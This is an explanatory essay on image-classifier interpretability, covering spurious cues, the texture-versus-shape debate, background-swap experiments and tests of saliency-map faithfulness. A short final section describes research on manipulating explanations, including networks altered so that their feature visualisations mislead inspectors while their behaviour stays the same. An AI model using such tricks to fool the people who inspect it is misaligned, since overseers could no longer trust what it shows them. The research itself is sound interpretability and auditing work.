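A billiard ball has no face and hardly any parts, and its outline is a circle from every direction. The only cues on the ball itself are its outline, its colour, a glossy highlight and, on some balls, a stripe or a number. The surroundings provide more cues, such as green cloth, neighbouring balls, a cue stick or the edge of a table.

ImageNet has no "billiard ball" label, so the most likely labels for one are "pool table" and the nine kinds of ball that ImageNet does include. Golf balls have dimples and tennis balls have fuzz, so a smooth white cue ball would probably come closest to "ping-pong ball", especially in a close-up, where almost nothing shows its size. In a wider shot, the cloth should make "pool table" more likely. The ball may do so too, since photographs of pool tables presumably often show balls.

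Whether the cloth is a spurious cue depends on the label. The cloth is part of a pool table, so a network that uses it for "pool table" is using the object. But if a CLIP user added "billiard ball" to the list and CLIP chose it for an empty green table, the cloth would be acting as a spurious cue, because it isn't part of a ball.

### How to separate the ball from the table

An experimenter can crop an image of a ball to remove the surroundings, or put the same ball on a different background. With a few more edits, they could test each cue.

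| Edited photograph | What the class scores would show |
|---|---|
| Ball alone on plain grey | How much the ball's own colour, gloss and outline contribute |
| Table with every ball painted out | How much the cloth and table contribute |
| Ball pasted onto cloth from another photograph | How much the cutting and pasting costs |
| Ball pasted onto grass | Whether any green background works like cloth |
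| Ball on cloth with its neighbours painted out | How much the other balls contribute |
| Ball on cloth in another colour, or without its highlight | How much colour or gloss contributes |

Pasting the ball onto matching cloth controls for rough edges around the ball, which could lower the score after a swap even if the new background did not. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) used this control in *Noise or Signal* when they swapped the backgrounds of animals, vehicles and musical instruments, but they did not test balls.

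The experimenter should test the ball and the cloth separately and together. Suppose the score for "pool table" is 1 for plain grey, 1 for the ball on grey, 6 for empty cloth and 8 for the ball on cloth. The ball adds nothing on grey but two points on cloth. Someone who tested only the ball on grey would conclude that it didn't matter, and someone who only painted the ball out of the original image would conclude that it did.

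### A cat with an elephant's skin

The best-known claim about such cues is that convolutional networks recognise objects by texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested this by putting texture and shape in conflict. They took 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, from 16 categories such as cat, bottle and truck, and 48 pictures of textures, such as elephant skin. Four convolutional networks had classified all of these pictures correctly. Style transfer then redrew the objects with the textures, producing 1,280 images. For a cat with an elephant's skin, a standard ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9%.

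When people and networks classified the same images, people chose the shape in 95.9% of their answers that matched either the shape or the texture. The figure was 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

Geirhos and colleagues defined a texture as a region whose statistics are the same throughout. By this definition, many copies of an object can form a texture. Some of their texture pictures showed rows of bottles, and a full rack of billiard balls would also count, though a single ball would not.

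They also showed that the preference depends on the training data. They repainted the ImageNet photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that the original textures no longer predicted the labels, and trained a new ResNet-50 on the repainted images. Its share of shape answers was 81%, compared with 22% for the same architecture trained on ordinary photographs. The new network's top five labels included the correct one for 82.6% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, while the ordinary network's top five included it for only 16.4% of the repainted ones.

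### How far small patches can go

If texture is enough to classify ImageNet photographs, a network that never combines distant parts of a picture should still do well. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built such networks and called them BagNets. A BagNet computes a score for every class from each small patch separately and averages the scores over all patches:

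S(c) = (1/N) Σₚ s(c, p),

where s(c, p) is the evidence for class c in patch p and N is the number of patches. The position of a patch makes no difference. A picture of five loose wheels would produce more evidence for "bicycle" than a picture of a whole bicycle, because the network ignores how the parts fit together. As with CAM, the scores s(c, p) form an exact saliency map.

A model limited to patches of 33 by 33 pixels ranked the correct label among its top five for 87.6% of photographs. A model limited to patches of 17 by 17 pixels did so for 80.5%, about as good as AlexNet. An ordinary ResNet-50, which can use the whole picture, reaches 92.9% in Geirhos and colleagues' tests.

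A network can classify most ImageNet photographs from small patches alone, but this doesn't prove that ordinary networks do so, so Brendel and Bethge looked for signs that they do. When they scrambled pictures while preserving their local patterns, VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people found many of the scrambled pictures hard to recognise. They also compared the effect of hiding several patches at once with the sum of the effects of hiding each one alone. In VGG-16, parts more than 30 pixels apart barely interacted. Deeper networks showed more interaction, so the idea that networks classify from small patches fits them less well.

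A 33-pixel patch can hold more than texture, such as an eye, a fingertip or a printed letter, and the BagNets' heatmaps for animals were often strong at eyes and legs. The experiment is therefore evidence that local patterns in general, not only textures, can decide the label. The next dispute was about which kind of local pattern classifiers use.

### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that the conflict experiment made networks more likely to answer by texture and people more likely to answer by shape. Style transfer carries over colour and pieces of outline along with the texture. The texture also covers the background, so it fills far more of the picture than the object does. The human participants answered by clicking icons that showed the outlines of the categories.

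Their own experiment weakened one kind of cue at a time, rather than making cues conflict, in 800 photographs from the same 16 categories. They cut each picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt overall shape, and used a 6 by 6 grid to disrupt local shape as well. A filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges reduced texture, and conversion to greyscale removed colour. Twenty people saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose from a list of words. The table shows accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the original photographs.

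| | 3 by 3 shuffle | 6 by 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| Vision transformer | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP (vision transformer) | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

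The basic ResNet-50 lost about a fifth of its accuracy when fine texture was removed and nearly three quarters when the small pieces were out of place. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape. Modern training greatly reduced the drop in accuracy with essentially the same architecture. The transformer did about as well as the ResNet-50 with modern training, so its design gave no obvious advantage here. CLIP came closest to people.

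The comparison between the columns is less secure than the comparison between the rows, because the edits were not equally strong. By Burgert and colleagues' own measures, a smoothing filter nearly identical to the one used in the test left about 52% of the texture in a photograph, whereas the 6 by 6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape. Shuffling may therefore have lowered scores more partly because it was the stronger edit. It also creates artificial edges between the pieces. When the researchers drew the edges from an 8 by 8 shuffle over intact pictures, the basic ResNet-50's score fell to 54%, compared with 7% for the full shuffle, so the edges alone lowered the score considerably but don't explain the whole drop.

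The results of both experiments can also be true of the same network. Suppose a class score is 2 × local shape + texture, and style transfer leaves the cat's local shape at 30% strength but gives the elephant's texture at full strength. "Cat" scores 0.6 and "elephant" scores 1, so the network appears to rely more on texture. In an ordinary photograph of a cat, where both cues are at full strength, removing the local shape lowers the "cat" score by 2, while removing the texture lowers it by 1.

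Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, also find that many of the conflict images are hard to recognise. When convolutional networks could choose any ImageNet label, their top answer matched the shape in only 4% of cases and the texture in 21%, so about three quarters matched neither. The ratio of shape answers to texture answers hides this, because a network that matches the shape in 8% of cases and the texture in 2% has the same ratio as one that matches them in 80% and 20%.

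Their replacement tests each cue in a separate picture. It has ten categories that people recognise by shape, such as clocks and hourglasses, and ten that they recognise by texture, such as strawberries and brain coral. A network gets 1 point if the correct label comes first among all labels, ½ if it comes second, ⅓ if it comes third, and so on. If A_shape and A_texture are the averages for the two kinds of picture, then

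texture preference = A_texture / (A_shape + A_texture).

A standard ResNet-50 scored 0.49, almost no preference, compared with 0.77 on the conflict images. But Kim and colleagues chose categories with one very distinctive cue. Their result shows that ResNet-50 can use either cue when it is clear, but it doesn't show how often texture decides the label of an ordinary photograph. They also criticise another reply to the original experiment, by Burgert and colleagues, for not fully accounting for fine texture.

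Older convolutional networks seem to depend heavily on patterns a few dozen pixels wide and much less on how those patterns fit together. The evidence supports this view better than the claim that convolutional networks simply prefer texture, which is too strong. Each piece of a 6 by 6 grid is about 37 pixels wide, close to the size of the largest BagNet patches. A row of scales at that size could be called "texture" or "local shape", depending partly on how the terms are defined.

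### Which labels depend on texture

Burgert and colleagues repeated their test for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. In 88.0% of them, disrupting local shape did more harm than smoothing texture. The classes that depended unusually little on local shape included corn, zebra, spider's web, guacamole and stone wall, most of which have a repeating pattern or no fixed form. Those that depended unusually heavily on texture included the sidewinder rattlesnake, the stingray, the bath towel and the Chesapeake Bay retriever.

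Texture mattered more here than in the test with 16 categories. After smoothing, the average class kept 62% of its accuracy, whereas the basic ResNet-50 had kept 79.5% in the smaller test. This may be because a network needs surface detail to tell one snake or breed of dog from another, but not to tell a dog from a truck. The 800 photographs in the smaller test were also mostly ones that a ResNet-50 had recognised with high confidence, which may have made them easier to recognise after editing.

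Burgert and colleagues trained the same ResNet-50 architecture from scratch on five collections of aerial and satellite photographs, with labels such as fields and residential areas. Smoothing the texture greatly reduced performance on all five. On most of their medical collections, removing colour substantially reduced performance. The architecture was fixed, so the pictures and labels determined which cue mattered most.

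A plain billiard ball has almost no surface texture to remove, so the smoothing filter should leave the ball itself nearly unchanged. The 6 by 6 shuffle would cut a large ball into curved pieces but might leave its highlight or number intact on one of them. In that case, a network that relied on the highlight would classify the shuffled image more accurately than one that relied on the round outline.

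### Fingers, spoons and arms

Brendel and Bethge searched the ImageNet validation photographs for the patches that gave their BagNets the most evidence for each class. For "tench", a freshwater fish, many of these patches showed fingers against a greenish background. Anglers typically pose holding the fish up, so fingers predict the label well.

Other patches led to wrong labels. Printed text contributed much of the score for "book jacket", and lettering near a miniskirt in one photograph led to that label. Typewriter keys counted as evidence for a handheld computer. A photograph of a cleaver was labelled "Granny Smith" because the edges of cut cucumber looked similar to an apple. VGG-16 also misclassified the miniskirt and cleaver photographs, although it can use much larger areas of a picture.

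Fong and Vedaldi tested an ordinary network directly and found that its "chocolate sauce" label for one photograph depended on a spoon. To learn whether spoons matter for the class as a whole, someone would have to remove them from many pictures of chocolate sauce and add them to pictures without any.

In 2015, Google researchers synthesised images that a classifier scored highly as "dumbbell", and the images showed arms attached to the weights. The network had evidently been trained on photographs of people lifting dumbbells. The images suggest that arms raised the score for the label, but a class visualisation can't show whether the network could recognise a dumbbell without one. A photograph of dumbbells on a rack would test that, and a photograph of a bare arm would test whether an arm is enough by itself.

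"Activation Atlas" predicted that pasting a baseball into a photograph of a grey whale would change the network's label to "great white shark", and a test confirmed it. A plausible reason is that the ball's red stitching on white leather resembles the gums and teeth of an open mouth.

Fingers and the baseball affect the label in different ways. Fingers often appear in photographs of tench, so the network learned the fingers themselves as a cue. Baseballs presumably don't appear with sharks, and the patch works because it activates a feature that responds to the shark's teeth. The O'Reilly article's explanation of "pool table" would be a similar case, with the frog's eyes activating a feature that normally responds to balls. Rebalancing the training photographs could weaken the link between fingers and tench, but would not obviously stop a baseball from activating the teeth feature.

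### Searching for spurious cues in bulk

Individual examples don't show how common the problem is. Salient ImageNet was an attempt to find such cues systematically. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) describes it as covering the five main features for each class in a subset of ImageNet, taken from highly active units in the layer before the class scores. People label each feature "core" if it reflects a meaningful connection with the object, or "spurious" if the connection is incidental. For "tench", scales would be core and fingers spurious. People have to make this judgement because the network's activations don't distinguish the two. The labels also cover only a few features per class, so they could miss a weaker spurious cue.

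In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) looked for combinations of units instead. They used a form of principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of measurements varies most, and made images showing what each component responded to. They then tested harmful cues on photographs that contained the cue but not the object, and found that the cue alone was enough to make a network predict the class. For tench, this would mean predicting the label from a picture of a hand with no fish.

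This is stronger evidence than a heatmap, since a heatmap of a photograph of a man holding a tench can't show what the network would do if the fish were missing. But it tests only whether the cue is enough to produce the label, and the network might still recognise a tench in open water without any fingers. Neuhaus and colleagues used their photographs to build a public test, Spurious ImageNet, which measures how strongly any ImageNet classifier relies on these cues. They also devised a correction, SpuFix, that reduces this reliance without new labels or retraining.

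### Blurring human faces

Fingers appear in ImageNet because many of its photographs include people, although only three of its labels are for people (scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player). In *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*, Yang, Yau and colleagues (2021) found 562,626 human faces in the dataset's 1.43 million photographs. About 17% of the photographs contained at least one face. This share was 59% for clothing and 48% for musical instruments, compared with less than 2% for birds. In 106 classes, more than half the photographs showed a face.

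A face could therefore be a useful spurious cue for labels such as "military uniform" or "volleyball". Yang and colleagues blurred all the faces they had found, then retrained and tested a range of convolutional networks on the blurred photographs. Accuracy fell by 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points. Covering the faces with a grey box instead lowered it by 0.3 to 1.0 points. Networks trained on the blurred photographs also did nearly as well as those trained on the originals when adapted to new tasks, including one that involved faces.

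Blurring faces lowered accuracy by an average of 0.4 points when any of the classifier's top five labels could count as correct. If that loss came entirely from the 17% of photographs with faces, accuracy on those photographs would have fallen by about 2.4 points, so human faces are evidently not essential for learning these labels.

This doesn't show that ordinary ImageNet networks ignore human faces. The networks in the experiment were trained on blurred photographs, so they could learn to use hands, clothes and bodies, or even the blurred patches, which still show where people are. To find out how much an ordinary network uses faces, the researchers would have to train it on the original photographs and blur the faces only in the test. The result also has little bearing on whether a tree frog's own face matters, since the aim was to blur only human faces.

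### Changing the background

Xiao and colleagues grouped ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, including dog, bird, insect and vehicle, and separated each object from its background. Networks trained only on the backgrounds labelled 40% to 50% of test pictures correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. The size of the gap left by the removed object may have helped, because some classes tend to fill more of the frame than others.

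That result shows that backgrounds contain information about the label, but an ordinary network may not use all of it. To measure how much it does use, Xiao and colleagues pasted each object onto the background of another photograph, either from the same class or from a randomly chosen one, and subtracted:

background gap = accuracy with a same-class background − accuracy with a random background.

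A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet classified 96.2% of the original photographs correctly. Its accuracy fell to 82.3% when objects were cut out and pasted onto backgrounds from the same class, and to 76.3% when the backgrounds came from random classes. Pasting therefore lowered accuracy by about 14 points even when the new background suited the object, more than twice the 6-point effect of changing to a random class. The gap between same-class and random backgrounds ranged from 6 to 14 points for the ImageNet-trained networks and from about 13 to 22 for networks trained only on the nine classes.

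Some backgrounds mislead networks much more than the averages suggest. For 87.5% of the objects, Xiao and colleagues found at least one background that made a network label the image with the background's class. One insect background made it label about half of the non-insect objects as insects. They also estimate that, for about 35% of photographs, networks trained on the nine classes need the background to get the label right. This may be too high, because they counted every photograph that a network classified correctly with its original background but not with a random one, and the pasting itself must cause some of those errors.

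Narrower labels, such as breeds, reduce the gap only slightly. Xiao and colleagues trained networks on the same pictures with either 9 broad labels or up to 144 narrow ones, and the narrowest labels reduced the gap by only 2.3 points, to 13.3. This is a smaller effect than one might expect, since related species often share a background and a network has to look at the animal to tell them apart. Training on randomly swapped backgrounds worked much better. It raised accuracy on pictures with random backgrounds by 17.3 points, although accuracy on the original photographs fell.

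More accurate networks were better at using backgrounds and less easily misled by them. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a network can become robust to unusual surroundings without losing accuracy. They also point out that people use context, for instance when an object is blurred.

### What newer networks still do

Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, ran background swaps on 35 networks, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and CLIP. They removed the objects from 1,137 ImageNet photographs, filled the gaps with a generative model, and pasted in objects from 918 classes. Instead of calling a background either right or wrong, they ranked the classes by distance from the one the background came from. The distance between classes i and j in one network is

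d(i, j) = 1 − cos(wᵢ, wⱼ),

where wᵢ is the list of final-layer weights for class i and cos measures how closely two lists point in the same direction. They averaged the distances, after putting them on a common scale, over ten networks. Two birds would usually be close together, while a bird and a television would be far apart.

Accuracy fell in all 35 networks as the distance grew, by between about 9 and 19 percentage points from the closest pairings to the most distant. The drop remained after the researchers allowed for the object's size and position and for differences between individual objects and backgrounds. CLIP showed the same pattern, so learning from captions had not removed its dependence on context.

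The distance comes from classifiers' own weights, so the result could be circular. Bersch and colleagues checked this with weights fitted to networks that had learned without labels, and found the same decline. Distances based on WordNet, or on CLIP's handling of the class names, gave different curves. The steady decline therefore depends specifically on how classifiers separate classes visually.

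The object still supplied most of the evidence. Putting it on a plain black, white or noisy background lowered accuracy by about 12 to 16 percentage points. With the object removed, six representative networks still picked its exact label from 1,000 possible labels for 13.3% of the backgrounds on average. About a quarter of their wrong answers were among the 25 classes closest to the correct one.

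The decline came mainly from natural scenes. In some scenes, more often ones connected with people, objects became easier to recognise as the mismatch grew. Bersch and colleagues suggest that natural scenes look more alike and so create stronger expectations. A pool hall is a scene connected with people, so it is hard to predict from these results how easily a billiard ball would be recognised on grass.

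They also examined one vision transformer's errors. Its label comes from the class token, but the same final calculation can also label each patch. In most of the additional errors on distant backgrounds, few patches supported the correct label, so the network had barely detected the object. In other errors, many patches supported the correct label but the class token did not. Re-ranking the labels using the patches raised accuracy by up to 5.7 points, but this was measured on the same images that the researchers had analysed, so the gain on new images could be smaller. A transformer with "billiard ball" on its list of labels could also make this second kind of error, with the patches over the ball supporting the right label while the surrounding grass changed the final label to "golf ball".

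## How faithful are these explanations to the network?

Swapping an image's background and running the network again directly measures how the background affects the label. A heatmap or synthesised image is less direct evidence, and it can look convincing for reasons unrelated to the network. For example, a map that traces a frog's outline could come from a program that traces outlines in any photograph. Researchers have devised several tests to catch such cases, but most of these tests have faults too.

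### Scrambling the weights

An edge detector is a program that marks sharp changes in an image's brightness, without using a classifier or learning from labels. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found that its output looked very similar to some saliency maps. They argued that a map that explains what a network has learned should change when the network loses that learning.

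Their randomisation test starts with a trained network, Inception v3 in the main experiment, and its saliency map for one photograph. The researchers replaced the weights of the last layer, which produces the class scores, with random numbers and computed the map again. They then randomised the next block of layers down, and continued through 17 blocks until no learned weights remained. At each stage they compared the new map with the original. In a second version they randomised one layer at a time and kept the others as trained.

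The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed as the weights did. Guided Backprop failed because its maps, though crisp and attractive, stayed the same however much of the network was random. It computes the gradient as usual, except that it sets negative values to zero when they pass back through a unit that replaces negative activations with zero. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Guided Backprop map by a Grad-CAM map, also failed.

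Integrated gradients and gradient × input gave mixed results. In a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird's shape remained visible after Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of the network. Both methods multiply something like a gradient by the pixel values, so the picture remains visible in the map. If the background has the value 0 and the bird has values near 10, multiplying by random numbers still gives 0 for the background and mostly larger numbers for the bird, but with random signs. The original and scrambled maps ranked the pixels in a similar order when the researchers ignored the signs, but the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers when they kept them. Someone looking at a map that shows only brightness would miss this change.

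In a companion test, the researchers instead shuffled the labels of a training set, such as one of handwritten digits, and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network can only guess the labels of new pictures. The gradient and Grad-CAM maps again changed. The Guided Backprop map changed somewhat, but it still marked most of a digit as positive evidence, which would look reasonable to anyone who didn't know the labels had been shuffled.

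### Disputes about the randomisation test

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, found that scrambling the network's weights and blurring the image rank explanation methods differently. In the blurring test, they blurred the regions that each method ranked highest in 1,000 ImageNet photographs and measured how far the network's output fell. Guided Backprop and layer-wise relevance propagation did much better on this test than the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients, although Guided Backprop does badly when researchers scramble the weights.

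One reason lies in how researchers compare the maps. A common measure, the structural similarity index, includes the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_A² and σ_B² measure how much each map varies within a patch, σ_AB measures how far they vary together, and C is a small constant. For two maps of unrelated noise σ_AB is about zero, so the index is close to zero and the method appears to pass with distinction. A map of pure noise would therefore beat any informative one. Gradient maps of deep networks are noisy, which may account for part of their good result.

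Another reason is that randomising the top of a network leaves much of it intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of plain lake water, changing the weights above them can't make the water affect the output, so a faithful map should leave it dark both before and after. When Binder and colleagues randomised VGG-16 from its twelfth layer upwards, the maps still marked a fish's outline and the contours of fingers, but not the lake or the grass. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry activations around a layer unchanged. Randomising one layer of such a network, ResNet-34, left many of the 1,000 class scores close to their old pattern, so a faithful map should also have stayed similar.

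The test's result also depends on the task. In most ImageNet photographs and all pictures of single digits, one centred object is the only thing to mark, and even a random network may respond mainly to it. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, built tasks without this problem. In one, each picture combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the object from one group of classes, here the espresso. Guided Backprop, which had failed the original test, passed this one, because its map marked only the espresso when the network was trained but both objects when it was random.

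These replies weaken the test but don't refute it. The argument about intact lower layers can't explain why Guided Backprop maps stayed the same when every layer was random, though Yona and Greenfeld's argument about single objects might. Binder and colleagues accept that changing a network's behaviour should change its explanation, but they would use the test only to pass or fail methods, not to rank those that pass.

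An unfaithful method can also pass the randomisation test. A program that always drew the gradient for "pool table" when asked about "tree frog" would pass, because its maps depend on the weights. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) therefore claims too much when it takes low similarity after randomisation to suggest that the marked regions are what its model sees. The result shows only that the map depends on the weights, which is necessary for a faithful map but also true of many unfaithful ones.

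### Deletion and insertion curves

The Deletion test that Picard and colleagues examined plots the falling score, and a smaller area under the curve is a better result for the map. An insertion test starts from an empty picture and restores the parts in the map's order, most important first, and a larger area is better.

The two can disagree, as they do for the invented frog classifier, whose score is 4 × min(1, eye + toes) + leaf. Each step in the table has a width of 1.

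| Order in the map | Scores during deletion | Area (lower is better) | Scores during insertion | Area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eye, toes, leaf | 5, 5, 1, 0 | 8.5 | 0, 4, 4, 5 | 10.5 |
| eye, leaf, toes | 5, 5, 4, 0 | 11.5 | 0, 4, 5, 5 | 11.5 |
| leaf, eye, toes | 5, 4, 4, 0 | 10.5 | 0, 1, 5, 5 | 8.5 |

The order "eye, leaf, toes" is the best of the three for insertion and the worst for deletion. The toes add nothing once the eye is visible, so a good insertion order leaves them until last. A good deletion order removes them early, because the evidence for a frog remains until both the eye and the toes are gone. Reporting faithfulness as a single number hides this difference.

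The problem Picard and colleagues found with replacements is more serious. Half-deleted pictures are unlike the training images, so the score may fall because the picture is strange rather than because the eye is missing. Zhang and Günther (2026) point out in *FAME* that black squares and noise add sharp edges, which may count as features of some class, and that blurring may remove little, because modern networks still classify heavily blurred images well.

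Hooker and colleagues proposed removing the top-ranked pixels from the photographs, training a new network on the altered pictures, and measuring its accuracy. Because the new network has trained on pictures with gaps, any loss of accuracy should reflect lost information rather than unfamiliarity with the gaps. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) reports that several saliency methods did hardly better in this test than a random ranking of the pixels.

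However, retraining changes what the test measures. If the original network used the frog's eye and the retrained one learns to use the toes, accuracy may not fall at all, even though the map correctly marked the eye. Filling the removed pixels with a fixed colour can also reveal the label, because the new network can learn to recognise a black region shaped like a frog. A later test called ROAD needs no retraining, and it fills the gaps with values interpolated from neighbouring pixels, which makes the gaps harder to recognise.

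### A test on breast scans

Poolpol and colleagues measured how much the replacement matters in medical images. They trained a vision transformer to classify MRI scans of single breasts as no lesion, benign or malignant, and compared seven saliency methods on 116 test scans. They deleted patches by painting over them in three different ways and by attention masking, which excludes them from the transformer's calculations. The table gives the area under the deletion curve for three of the saliency methods and a random order.

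| Order of deletion | Black | Scan's darkest value | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, the best method was barely distinguishable from a random order. The researchers had set "black" to a value outside the range of any test scan, so a few such patches probably disrupted the network wherever they were. Attention masking separated the methods much better. The top two methods swapped ranks between columns, but the gaps between them were smaller than the uncertainty in the figures. Both consistently beat a random order when the deletion was reasonable.

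They also found that some comparisons between methods are unfair, because Grad-CAM's maps are specific to a label and plain attention maps are not. When the researchers averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three labels to remove this advantage, its deletion area under attention masking rose from 0.336 to 0.475. That is worse than a plain attention map's 0.407 and close to the random order's 0.512, so much of Grad-CAM's lead had come from its maps being label-specific. The network classified only 57% of the test scans correctly. This doesn't invalidate the comparison, since a map can faithfully describe a poor classifier, but the ranking may differ for better ones.

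For malignant scans, most of the maps made for a particular label marked the lesion, but their deletion scores differed substantially. A doctor who judged the maps by whether they marked the lesion would not have noticed the difference.

### When the map misses the object

A saliency map can also miss what a person expects it to mark. The method may be at fault, or the network may have relied on something else. In *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, Jaheen (2026) separates these possibilities for X-rays of breasts with known cancers. Dense breast tissue looks white on these X-rays, as many cancers do.

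The brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell on or very near the cancer in 58% of images of non-dense breasts but only 44% of images of dense breasts. Jaheen checked the chance level, because a random point hits a large lesion more often than a small one. The chance level was slightly higher for dense breasts, so it could not explain the gap. Differences in cancer type explained about half of the gap or more, depending on the measure. Dense breasts more often had calcifications, clusters of tiny specks, which all the maps located less well than solid lumps.

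Two controls compared the maps with images that did not depend on training. Lesions in dense breasts also stood out less in the output of a simple filter that marks small bright spots, but the gap was smaller than with Grad-CAM. Maps from networks with random weights showed no gap. The extra gap in the Grad-CAM maps therefore depended at least partly on what the networks had learned.

Jaheen also measured the networks' reliance on the lesion without using a map:

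reliance = drop in score when the lesion is filled in − average drop when similar areas elsewhere are filled in.

Reliance was lower in dense breasts, so some of the maps that missed the cancer may have accurately shown that the classifiers made less use of it. The subtraction is also useful for the frog, because painting over any part of a photograph may lower the score a little, and only the extra drop from painting over the eye is evidence that the classifier uses the eye.

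### What the impossibility theorems prove

The tests so far examine particular methods on particular networks. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a limit for all methods that are both complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is complete if the credits it gives to features add up to the rise in score from the baseline. It is linear if, when the score is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the credit it would get on its own.

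An example with a single feature shows the problem. The feature, "eye", is the brightness of the frog's eye, which is 1 in the photograph and 0 in the baseline. Three invented networks all have a score of 0 at the baseline and 2 at the photograph.

| Network | Score between baseline and photograph | Effect of dimming the eye slightly | Credit for the eye |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Rises steadily to 2 | Score falls | 2 |
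| B | Rises to 2 halfway, then stays level | No change | 2 |
| C | Rises to 3 at three quarters, then drops to 2 | Score rises | 2 |

Completeness forces the credit to be 2 in each case, so someone who sees only the credit can't tell whether dimming the eye would lower the score, raise it or leave it unchanged. Credits can also differ between networks that respond to small changes in the same way. A network that matched B near the photograph but scored −3 at the baseline would give the eye a credit of 5.

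The main theorem extends this to many features. Choose any behaviour of the score near the photograph and any amount of credit, and there is a network that has both. Suppose a user wants to tell networks that respond to small changes in a feature from networks that ignore them, using only the credit. Sensitivity is the rate at which the user recognises the first kind, and specificity is the rate for the second, each taken for the least favourable network. Then

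sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1,

and a coin toss already reaches 1.

The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its present value and that the baseline gives some weight to values outside the range the user is asking about. It also assumes that the set of networks under consideration is rich enough to include simple functions made of straight pieces, which holds for ordinary neural networks of reasonable size but not for linear classifiers. The result doesn't cover the plain gradient, and Bilodeau and colleagues show that the gradient can be used to answer questions correctly about sufficiently small changes.

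The result about integrated gradients is a worst case over all possible networks, so it doesn't prove that the method misleads users about a typical trained classifier. Training might produce only networks for which the credit given to each feature agrees with the network's behaviour. To check this, the researchers trained ten networks for each dataset and compared the credits with what happened when they changed one feature at a time. For image classifiers, all the methods they tried, including the gradient and LIME, performed close to random guessing. The features were single pixels, though, and few people read a saliency map one pixel at a time. The experiment is weaker evidence about how these methods perform on an area the size of an eye.

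Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the exact question first, then running the network many times on inputs changed to answer it. For the frog, this means editing the eye in many ways and recording the network's score each time.

### What lies beneath a bright spot

Grad-CAM's class activation maps may also be unfaithful because enlarging their coarse grid to cover the photograph assumes that each cell depends only on the pixels beneath it. In "FAME", Zhang and Günther tested this assumption one cell at a time. They changed the photograph in small steps to bring the cell's activations towards zero, then recorded which pixels had changed most.

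When ResNet101 processed a photograph of a bear, some cells depended mainly on the head or an ear, while others depended on large parts of the body and the background. In a shallower face recognition network, cells drew on fairly fixed local areas, whereas in deeper ones the cells along the top of the grid drew on the middle of the face.

Zhang and Günther support this with example images but don't count how often it happens. Their search also adapts a method for fooling networks, and the pixels that can most easily suppress an activation need not be the ones that produced it. Still, the basic point follows from the design of deep convolutional networks, where each layer widens the area that a unit can draw on. A class activation map can correctly show that a cell contributed to "tree frog" and still mislead about the photograph, because a bright spot over the eye might reflect the toes or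 the leaf beside it. BagNets avoid the problem because each score depends only on a small patch.

### Manipulated explanations

Poolpol and colleagues cite two studies in which changes too slight to notice in an image altered its saliency map. Anyone who supplies a photograph could therefore influence its explanation to deceive the user.

Feature visualisation is open to manipulation through the network itself. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Trust Your Eyes*, altered networks so that they treated photographs almost exactly as before but produced unrelated visualisations. The method exploits the fact that the images in a search, which starts from noise, look very different from photographs. In simplified form, the altered unit computes

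a(x) = d(x) × f(x) + (1 − d(x)) × g(x).

Here f is the original unit, g responds to a picture the manipulator has chosen, and d is a detector that outputs a value near 1 for photographs and near 0 for synthetic images. The manipulated unit behaves like f on a photograph of a frog. During the search, d is near 0, so the program moves towards the manipulator's picture. Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, later achieved a similar effect by further training an existing network, without adding parts that an inspector might notice.

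Such manipulation takes deliberate work, and there is no reason to think ordinary training produces anything like the detector d. The result matters most when the network's supplier has an interest in how the network looks.

### Do synthetic images take the same path as photographs?

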